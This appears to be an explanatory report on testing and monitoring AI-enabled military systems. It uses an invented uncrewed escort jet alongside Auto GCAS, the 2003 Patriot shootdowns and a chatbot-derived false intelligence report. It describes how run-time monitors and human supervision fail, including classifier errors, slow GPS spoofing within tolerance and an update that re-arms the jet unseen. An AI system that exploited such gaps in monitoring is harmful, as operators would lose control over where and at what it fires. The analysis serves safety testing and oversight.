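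The jet turns more smoothly than it would with a sudden switch to the backup, but it has to start sooner. It begins to turn 8.5 kilometres from the boundary, compared with 6 kilometres under the simple rule in the earlier example. A larger *k* would allow a later and sharper turn.

These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the jet. If the real jet turns more slowly than the model, it can leave the safe set even if the proof is correct. Engineers can allow for this by adding a buffer or calculating the margin for a range of winds and delays, but they still need to test the real machine. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot designed to grasp debris in space, whose run-time monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced. The same experiments showed that the physical robot could not meet some requirements it had seemed to meet in simulation.

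### Pulling out of a dive

Run-time assurance suits ground avoidance because the limit is clear and the backup manoeuvre is simple. For example, if the escort jet is in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, its backup could be a 5 g pull-out, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the jet's weight.

Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g, leaving 4 g, or 39.2 metres per second squared, to bend the flight path upwards. The jet therefore follows a circle with a radius of 250² / 39.2, or about 1,593 metres. It loses 213 metres of height before it is level, which is the radius multiplied by (1 − cos 30°).

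Before the pull-out begins, the jet is descending at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 metres per second. If the pull-out is delayed by half a second, the jet loses another 63 metres. The recovery therefore has to start above roughly 276 metres, plus a margin for error.

The answer depends heavily on the angle of the dive:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-out | Height lost in a half-second delay | Total |
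|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 22 m | 46 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 63 m | 276 m |
| 45° | 467 m | 88 m | 555 m |

A monitor that always acted at 276 metres would act far too late in a 45-degree dive, and one that always acted at 555 metres would interrupt a shallow dive with about 500 metres to spare.

The calculation assumes that the ground is flat, the altitude reading is exact, the speed stays constant, and the jet reaches 5 g instantly with its wings already level. A jet that is banked or upside down has to roll first, and in the 30-degree dive it loses another 125 metres of altitude for every second it spends rolling. Treating gravity as pulling fully against the turn throughout adds a small safety margin. Gravity pulls slightly less against the turn while the jet is still pointing down, and allowing for that reduces the altitude loss in the 30-degree pull-out from 213 metres to 210.

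### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The Air Force has used this method on F-16s since late 2014 in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the human pilot as the primary controller. The system is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

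Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take in one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path, with a buffer added, touches the terrain, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

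Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A Lockheed Martin executive said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The company's web page gives the same totals beside fleet figures from about 2019, so the totals may be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

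Counting saves also requires judging what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which use a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with all three saves, but Lockheed Martin counted only one as definite. The totals also leave out crashes the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths.

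Even so, this is unusually good evidence for a safety system because it comes from real emergencies in aircraft that were in service. In the Arizona case, the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered in time.

### Getting pilots to leave it on

A system that takes control unnecessarily can ruin an attack run or frighten the pilot. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

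The developers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. For low flying, they can also choose a setting with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

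Researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when a takeover would feel unnecessary. Pilots wanted to pull up at least about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when they could still recover. The team set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

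In the 30-degree dive above, the last moment to pull up comes at 276 metres. An alert pilot would pull up by about 463 metres, 1.5 seconds earlier, and the system would act between about 376 and 307 metres, so an alert pilot should rarely notice it. But acting this late leaves a thin margin. If the altitude reading were 50 metres too high, the latest of those recoveries would start below 276 metres.

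The Navy has been slower to adopt the idea. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes its tests of a similar system on older F/A-18 Hornets from 2023 to 2025. The system first gives visual and spoken warnings, and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. The Navy flew 64 test flights, including 16 to check for unwanted warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The team reported only minor anomalies.

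Sixteen flights are too few to show that unwanted recoveries are rare, although each flight probably included many low passes. Pilots together fly thousands of hours a year, so they will learn more about unwanted recoveries in service than the testers could.

The Navy is adopting Auto GCAS itself for its newer Super Hornets and Growlers. It told Congress that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that installation is about to begin, roughly 12 years after the first F-16s received the system.

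### Limits on a weapon

Engineers can put a similar monitor between the escort jet's mission software and its missiles. When the software sends a command to fire, the monitor checks a few conditions before the launcher receives it. If they aren't met, the backup action is to hold fire.

Under the Department of Defense's weapons directive, a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the intended limits has to end it or get further input from an operator. For the escort jet, that could work as follows:

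| Limit | What the monitor checks | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether the predicted point of impact is far enough inside the boundary the pilot entered | The jet holds fire or asks the pilot to approve a new area |
| Time | Whether the missile will arrive before the pilot's permission runs out | The jet holds fire or asks the pilot to renew the permission |
| Target type | Whether the classifier's label is on the pilot's list | The jet holds fire or asks the pilot to identify the aircraft |

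The monitor also has to account for the missile's flight time. If permission lasts 10 minutes and the missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, the jet has to fire within 9 minutes and 20 seconds of the pilot's last confirmation. In those 40 seconds, a target flying at 300 metres per second can travel 12 kilometres. If the target turns to flee, an impact predicted 5 kilometres inside the boundary could happen outside it. The engineers need either a wider margin or a missile that the jet can steer away or destroy in flight.

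Asking the pilot works only if the radio link is up and the pilot has time to answer. When an enemy jams the link, the jet can comply with the directive only by ending the engagement, even if that leaves the fighter undefended. The jet may sometimes have no safe option, and then the monitor can only apply a choice people made before take-off.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose the escort jet is diving towards the ground just inside its boundary, and the only recovery that works in time would carry it across. Engineers can check and upgrade monitors more easily if each limit has its own, but the decision logic then needs an order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, and may let the aircraft cross a boundary to avoid the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that stays within both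 limits, but it would cost more and take longer to build.

Saving the pilot is a priority in a crewed aircraft. The escort jet has nobody aboard, so letting it crash may be better than letting it cross the boundary if an airline route lies on the other side.

A limit can cause harm in a situation its designers overlooked. In June 2025, a drone boat capsized the towboat it was tied to because it was following a rule to stay 80 metres from other objects. Engineers can add an interlock, which blocks an automatic manoeuvre when it would be dangerous, such as when a robot is physically connected to another machine. Auto GCAS has interlocks for landing and refuelling. An interlock on the drone boat would have had to detect the tow rope.

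### What a monitor cannot measure

Monitors work well for altitude, speed, distance and elapsed time, because simple instruments can measure them. In a simulated warehouse that Farrell and colleagues describe, for example, a monitor checked how far a robot was from a human worker. But no simple sensor can determine whether a vehicle is an ambulance or whether a distant aircraft is a friendly tanker.

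The target-type check differs from the other two because the monitor has to rely on the classifier's label. If the classifier mistakes a tanker for a bomber, it will also mislead the monitor. Engineers can prove that the jet never fires at anything labelled "tanker", but they can't prove that the classifier, which is larger than the monitor, gives every tanker that label.

A second classifier could check the first. If each misses 5% of tankers and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. But classifiers trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will miss 2.5% of tankers, ten times as many.

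The monitor could also use facts that are easier to measure, blocking shots at any aircraft that transmits a friendly or civilian code or flies inside a published airline route. These rules do not depend on the classifier and would prevent some of the worst mistakes. They would not protect a tanker that flew outside those routes with its transmitter off, and an enemy could imitate a civilian code.

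The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that it is a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. Run-time assurance therefore protects much better against mishaps than against unintended engagements. It can keep the escort jet from hitting the ground or leaving its area, but it cannot reliably pick out the right target within that area.

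### When the position is wrong

Even a limit on area depends on how accurately the jet can determine its position. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It also relies on the computers that supply its data. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why the air force had not yet installed Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports a former F-16 instructor's caution that the system could not have worked if the mission computer had failed.

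An enemy can attack the jet's position in two ways. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones.

A jet whose satellite navigation is jammed can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the estimate drifts. In the earlier example, the escort jet began its turn 6 kilometres from the boundary and needed 5.5 kilometres to complete it, leaving half a kilometre for navigation errors. If the estimate drifts by 1.5 kilometres an hour, the drift uses up that margin in 20 minutes. The monitor can start the turn earlier as the uncertainty grows. After an hour without satellite navigation, it would have to start the turn 7 kilometres from the boundary, and the area the jet could use would keep shrinking.

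Spoofing is more dangerous because the monitor may not detect it. The monitor can compare the satellite position with the position estimated from the motion sensors and reject a sudden jump, but an enemy who shifts the false position slowly may stay within the tolerance. The weapons directive requires AI-enabled weapons to be resilient against spoofing but does not set a test for this.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor's data becomes unreliable. Auto GCAS stops intervening, which is sensible because a pilot is usually still flying the aircraft, but an uncrewed jet needs another plan. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS, that is designed to retrace its path and land safely after a failure. The escort jet could similarly retrace its path and hold fire until it had a reliable position. But an enemy who learned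 of that rule could stop the jet from firing, and leave the fighter without its escort, just by jamming the jet's navigation.

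## Preparing people to supervise the system

The escort jet's run-time monitor cannot tell a tanker from a bomber, so the last check on a wrong shot is often the pilot in the crewed fighter. That pilot is a real safeguard only if all of these are true:

- The pilot understands what the jet is doing, including which mode it is in and what it is about to fire at.
- The pilot notices when the software is wrong.
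- The pilot has time to act before the missile leaves.
- The pilot has the authority to overrule the software, and a control that works.

A weakness in any of the four steps weakens the whole safeguard. If the jet is about to fire at a tanker, and the pilot has a 90% chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, the pilot will stop about 66% of such shots (0.9⁴), and about one in three will go ahead.

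Time is the easiest of these to calculate, and it can make a pilot who is a good safeguard for one jet a poor one for two. In an invented example, an escort jet alerts the pilot to an aircraft 20 kilometres away that is closing at 500 metres per second. The jet has to fire before the aircraft comes within 10 kilometres, so the pilot has 20 seconds. Noticing the alert takes 3 seconds, checking the radar picture takes 8 and pressing the cease-fire control takes 2, which leaves 7 to spare. If a second escort jet raises an alert at the same moment, the pilot needs 26 seconds to deal with both and finishes the second 6 seconds too late.

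### What the directive requires

The weapons directive requires displays and controls that trained operators can understand and use to see the system's status and switch functions on and off. Senior officials check for this before fielding, but the requirement applies to exempt weapons too. The services must also train operators and commanders to understand what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes, and periodically review that training.

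The required status feedback will show the pilot that the escort jet is in defensive mode, but it may not help the pilot notice a mistake by the classifier. A display can be clear and up to date and still label a tanker "hostile, 97%." To check that label, the pilot needs other information, such as the aircraft's track, its missing identification code and its distance from the nearest tanker route. The directive does not require a display to show any of this.

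### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies them.

On 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A nearby Patriot battery sent it an electronic request to identify itself. The Tornado did not answer, and its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

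The crew had about one minute to decide. The RAF's board of inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats, not on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. The software's criteria were just as generic, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower.

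Several other protections had already failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without a working signal. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

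The Patriot crew could have held fire, and a minute was arguably long enough to do so, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. If all three were looking at the same false track, the second and third opinions provided almost no independent check on the first.

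### Why so few errors were enough

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, noted that Patriot crews rarely faced a real target. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because about 60 Patriot units were in the region, the board estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

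Suppose the Patriot software tracked two million objects that were not missiles and wrongly labelled one in a million of them as a missile. If it also correctly labelled nine missiles, a crew that fired at every label would be wrong in 2 of 11 engagements. The error rate is invented, but the result matches Breaking Defense's count of 11 Patriot launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft. Crews who almost never see a false label will learn to trust the labels, even though nearly one in five is false in this example.

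US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, was more worried about the crews' lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

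*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem to Patriot's development, when the software contractors were out of touch with the soldiers who would use it. It argues that a better culture within the Army would not have prevented the malfunction. The overly broad missile criteria support the point about development. But the RAF board also listed firing doctrine and training among its eight contributory factors, and the Army controlled both. If Central Command was right that the crew followed the rules, disciplining them would not have stopped the next crew from firing too.

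John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years of Patriot experience, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", according to Breaking Defense. In the Tornado shootdown, people were in the loop in the ordinary sense, because the Patriot crew decided to launch. But if a crew approves whatever the software proposes, the risk of a wrong shot is the same as it would be with no crew.

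### What was changed

The senior RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every crew check their aircraft's identification signal with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that any failure of the identification equipment would set off a cockpit warning. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the department to fix the encrypted identification system, which had already performed badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

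Giving operators more control would not have been enough, because the crew that fired on the Tornado already had the final decision. They also needed training on false alarms and a connection to the wider air picture. Any extra delay is also risky. The Army taught crews to fire early because a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may die.

Such habits can differ between services. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, and that their training and policies influence automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

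### Measuring whether trust is justified

Before the military fields the escort jet, testers need to find out whether pilots will behave as the Patriot crews did, but they have no settled method for doing so. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

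Testers can measure pilots' workload by asking them to rate it after a flight. They can also give pilots a side task, such as answering radio calls, and record how much more slowly the pilots respond as the number of escort jets rises.

They can also time the pilots' responses, although an average may hide the dangerous cases. For example, a pilot with 20 seconds to respond might take 5 seconds nine times out of ten and 30 seconds the other time. The average is 7.5 seconds, well under the limit, but the pilot is too late one time in ten.

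Reliance is harder to measure because testers have to include cases where the software is wrong. In the invented test below, the escort jet's software proposes 200 decisions to fire or hold fire, of which 180 are right.

| Pilot | Accepts a right decision (out of 180) | Overrides a wrong one (out of 20) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 180 | 0 | 90% |
| Checks each decision | 171 | 14 | 92.5% |
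| Distrusts the software | 126 | 18 | 72% |

The pilot who accepts everything scores only 2.5 points lower than the one who checks, but prevents none of the 20 errors. The distrustful pilot catches the most errors but also overrides 54 correct decisions, and so does worse than the software alone. Testers would miss one of these problems if they reported only the share of correct outcomes or only the share of errors caught.

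Twenty errors are also too few to measure precisely what share a pilot catches. A pilot who catches 14 of them has a measured rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

Adding more errors makes the test less realistic, because pilots who see a mistake in every ten decisions will look out for the next one. In service the rate might be one in a thousand, and a pilot who has watched hundreds of right decisions in a row may have stopped checking. At that rate, testers would need about 20,000 decisions to see 20 errors. A sensible compromise is to run long, uneventful sessions with a few hidden errors and combine the results from many pilots. Those pilots should come from ordinary squadrons, since test pilots have more practice at looking for faults.

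### The dogfighting programme's trust experiments

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI agents in control of the X-62A, also tried to measure pilots' trust in them, specifically whether a pilot would leave the dogfighting to the AI while concentrating on the larger battle, much as the escort jet's pilot would have to.

Air Force test pilots made many flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. Cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School also held a simulator event to assess how well pilots and AI agents were aligned, and it planned to follow this with X-62A flights to calibrate trust. Space War's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes these methods but does not report trust scores or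 the number of pilots.

Body sensors can pick up unease that a pilot does not admit on a questionnaire or has forgotten by landing. But their readings are harder to interpret in a fast jet, where a racing heart could come from distrust, a hard turn or a sudden threat elsewhere in the battle.

A calm pilot can also be unsafe. The Patriot crews trusted their software too much, and testers relying on a sensor would have counted that trust as a success. Physiological data become useful for safety when testers compare them with the software's performance, to see whether pilots grow uneasy when the AI is about to make a mistake and relax when it isn't.

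### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

People can over-rely on software that is not connected to a weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it.

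The report came from a special operations analyst who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

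The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It formatted a chatbot's guess like an ordinary intelligence report, so readers had little reason to question it, just as the Patriot crew had little reason to question a standard missile symbol. People eventually caught the error, which they had time to do because a boarding takes much longer to organise than a missile launch.

The account comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military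 AI failures*.

Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology put analysts under pressure to work faster. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The weapons directive's training requirements would not have helped, because they apply to weapons, not an analyst's chatbot.

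### People make these mistakes too

Soldiers misidentified targets long before they had software to help identify them. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire can account for up to 20% of wartime casualties. In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of those it examined to misidentification, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

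That figure shows how much improvement is possible, but existing systems may not achieve it. The benefit also depends on how many strikes the military carries out. Suppose 100 civilians die in a campaign, 50 of them through misidentification, and new software halves the rate of misidentification per strike. If the number of strikes stays the same, 25 fewer people die. If faster targeting doubles the number of strikes, 50 people still die through misidentification, but deaths from other causes rise from 50 to 100, bringing the total to 150.

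Patriot's record in 2003 is some of the best evidence for automation. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but it objected to running the system that way when many friendly aircraft were in the air.

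Recent mistakes are hard to blame on people or machines alone. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming cruise missile. People fired the missiles, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some systemic.

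Accounts of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 differ more sharply. United Nations investigators put the death toll at 157, including about 123 children. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, not AI. Military investigators later found that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems had failed to share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg, cited by The Western Journal, reported that the military investigators also found outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the department's AI-enabled targeting software.

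These findings can all be true. Software that reliably delivered the analyst's note to the strike planners might have saved the school. The planners might also have looked for the note themselves if they had trusted Maven less.

For the escort jet, testers could run the same simulated encounters with the pilot alone, the software alone and the two together, counting wrong shots and missed threats separately each time. If the pair fires on as many tankers as the software does alone, the pilot's supervision is not preventing wrong shots, and the programme cannot count it as a safeguard.

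## Monitoring and re-testing after fielding

Senior officials approve the escort jet for fielding based on tests of one version of its software, in particular conditions and against the enemy tactics testers knew about. A year later, engineers may have updated the software a dozen times, the enemy will have studied the jet, and commanders may have moved it to a different sea. The approval does not expire, so someone has to notice when the evidence no longer applies to the jet in service.

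### Drift

Conditions can change while the software stays the same. Engineers call this drift. An airline may start flying a type of airliner that the classifier has never seen. The jet's radar may age and produce noisier images. Commanders may send the jet out mostly at dawn, although testers had flown mostly at noon. An enemy also changes conditions on purpose, using what it learns from each engagement about which decoys work.

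Some drift is easy to spot from the share of objects that the classifier labels "type unknown". Suppose that share was 4% during testing, and the fleet meets 500 objects a month. Engineers would expect about 20 unknowns a month, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 33. If the true share doubles to 8%, there is an 86% chance that the first month's count will exceed 33. This check works even if nobody knows what the objects really were. But it would miss a decoy that the classifier labels "bomber" with full confidence, because that decoy would not add to the count of unknowns.

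The most dangerous errors, missed hostile aircraft, are harder to count. In the earlier example, 50 of every 10,000 objects were hostile, so a fleet that meets 500 objects a month would meet about 30 hostile aircraft a year. If recall fell from 95% to 70%, the fleet would miss nine of them instead of one or two. Engineers would learn of a miss only if someone later identified the aircraft by other means, such as comparing the jet's recordings with ground radar and flight plans.

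The Department of Defense's weapons directive requires the services to monitor every weapon it covers, including those exempt from senior review, for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing. The operational test director sets the standards for collecting data after fielding. For weapons that go through senior review, officials must also check that the monitoring covers changes in "data inputs" and use, which the general rule does not mention. The programme office for an exempt weapon could therefore argue that it does not have to monitor for noisier images from an ageing radar, because they change neither the design nor the environment.

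### The rules for re-testing

The directive's rules on re-testing also apply to exempt weapons. They take effect after initial operational testing, the first full round of trials by representative users. From then on, the service must collect data from the system as the operational test director instructs, and test any further change to make sure it has not degraded "critical safety features". Software tests must use the best methods the department has, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

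The directive does not define "critical safety feature". The escort jet's cease-fire command and area limit would obviously qualify. The classifier's accuracy on tankers should also qualify, because a pilot with 20 seconds to decide relies on it. But a programme office could treat accuracy as a matter of performance rather than safety.

The directive also doesn't specify which earlier version testers should compare an update with. Suppose the classifier mistakes 1% of tankers for hostile aircraft when officials approve it, and testers accept any update that adds no more than a quarter of a percentage point to the previous version's error rate. After 12 monthly updates the rate could be 4%, even though every update passed. Testers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one that officials approved.

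Tests of an update also have to identify any new operating states. An operating state describes the system's status at a given moment. For the escort jet, one state might be "defensive mode, radio link jammed, satellite navigation working". With three modes (weapons off, assisted and defensive), two link conditions and two navigation sources, the jet has 12 states. If engineers add a third navigation source, such as matching the ground below to a map, the jet has 18 states, and testers must examine the six new ones. The directive calls for additional tests of each new or revised state, as the operational test director instructs.

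A table called a state transition matrix records how the system can move from one state to another. This is a reduced version for the escort jet:

| From | To weapons off | To assisted | To defensive, link working | To defensive, link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons off | – | Pilot selects it | Pilot selects it | Never |
| Assisted | Pilot selects it, or the link fails | – | Pilot selects it | Never |
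| Defensive, link working | Pilot selects it, or permission runs out | Pilot selects it | – | Enemy jams the link |
| Defensive, link jammed | Permission runs out | Never | Link recovers | – |

Suppose the jet switches its weapons off if permission runs out while an enemy is jamming the link. An update then changes one cell of the table, so that the jet returns to defensive mode by itself once the link recovers. The update adds no states, and the jet behaves in each state as before, but it can now arm itself without the pilot's knowledge.

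Under the directive, a change to the matrix "may require" repeating operational testing for the whole system. A drone boat illustrated the danger in 2025 when it entered its autonomous mode while under tow and capsized the towboat. Still, a harmless change does not justify months of trials, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the operational test director, whose office the department has cut.

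Rules about states work better for hand-written code than for learned components. Retraining the classifier changes nothing in the table, but the jet may now fire at aircraft it would have ignored before. Testers would have to rely on the broader rule about safety features to catch that change.

### Fixing faults quickly

Engineers need to correct faults quickly once they find them, so the department requires tests of AI-enabled weapons to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Senior review requires "timely correction" of unintended behaviour, but the directive does not specify how many hours or days that allows.

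Quick reprogramming helps the escort jet against new decoys, but it also creates pressure to shorten re-testing, which is often the easiest part of the response to cut. Suppose engineers need two days to collect images of a new decoy and one day to retrain the classifier, testers then need ten days to check it, and installation takes one more day. The response takes 14 days. If the enemy changes its decoys every 21 days, the jets have a classifier that works against the current decoys for only seven days of each cycle. Cutting the tests to three days would double that to 14. A commander would notice the extra week of protection immediately, but would not see the faults that the missing tests would have found until something went wrong.

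Testers can save time more safely by preparing in advance, for example by building a library of recorded missions that a computer can run through new software overnight. Commanders can also withdraw the affected function while the tests continue. A commander could turn off defensive mode and keep assisted mode, for example, but the fighter would then depend on its pilot's reactions for two weeks. The department's ethical principles for AI require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

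### One update to the escort jet

Suppose an enemy starts launching decoys that look like fighters on radar, and 60% of them fool the escort jet's classifier. Engineers retrain it with 3,000 images of the decoys and change nothing else on the jet. When they test it on new images, only 10% of the decoys fool it, and its overall accuracy has risen.

Retraining can still have made the classifier worse at something important. The internal numbers that the engineers adjusted to deal with decoys also affect how the classifier labels tankers, so testers run both versions on the same 500 tanker images, each from a different flight. The old version mistakes 5 tankers for hostile aircraft and the new version mistakes 15. The new version corrects four of the old errors but adds 14 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad among the 18 images on which they disagree would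 happen only about 1.5% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse at recognizing tankers, although testers who looked only at overall accuracy would have passed it.

The engineers add more tankers to the training data and produce a third version, which resists the decoys and does no worse on tankers than the original. Testers can then go through the rest of the evidence:

| Earlier evidence | After the update | Reason |
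|---|---|---|
| Proof that the turn-back code is correct | Still holds | The code is the same and does not use the classifier |
| Test flights of turns and dives | Still hold | The airframe, engine, weight and autopilot are the same |
| Bench tests of the jet's computers | Repeat the timing tests | The new classifier may run more slowly or take computing power from other software |
| Classifier scores | Repeat in full, with decoy images the developers have not seen | The old scores describe a model that the jet no longer carries |
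| Searches for inputs that mislead the classifier | Repeat | Retraining can remove old weaknesses and create new ones |
| The 299 mission trials | Replay the recordings through the new software, then fly a sample | The new labels may lead the jet to act differently |
| The monitor's checks on area and time | Still hold | They depend on position and a clock |
| The monitor's check on target type | Repeat | It relies on the classifier's label |
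| Trials of how well pilots catch errors | Repeat some | Pilots have learned to expect the old version's mistakes |

Earlier test results still hold only if the parts of the system they cover have not changed. Engineers can confirm this in minutes by comparing the installed files with the tested ones.

The mission trials are the hardest tests to repeat. Replaying a recorded mission takes little effort, but the enemy aircraft in the recording cannot react to anything the jet does differently. If the new label would have made the jet turn left instead of right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Until testers have flown another 299 missions without a failure, the claim that fewer than 1% of missions fail depends partly on an argument that the new labels seldom change what the jet does.

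The service that owns the jet has to carry out these tests, and the operational test director can order more for new or revised states. If the results show that a hazard has become more likely, an official senior enough for the new level of risk has to accept that risk. The directive also requires the service to ensure that a planned modification is legally reviewed.

It is less clear whether the senior officials who approved the jet must approve it again. Both the algorithm and the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed, but the directive requires a new review only if the changes are substantial. The new version probably falls within the original approval if that covered use against radar decoys in general, but the officials should probably review it again if they approved it for use against two named types of decoy.

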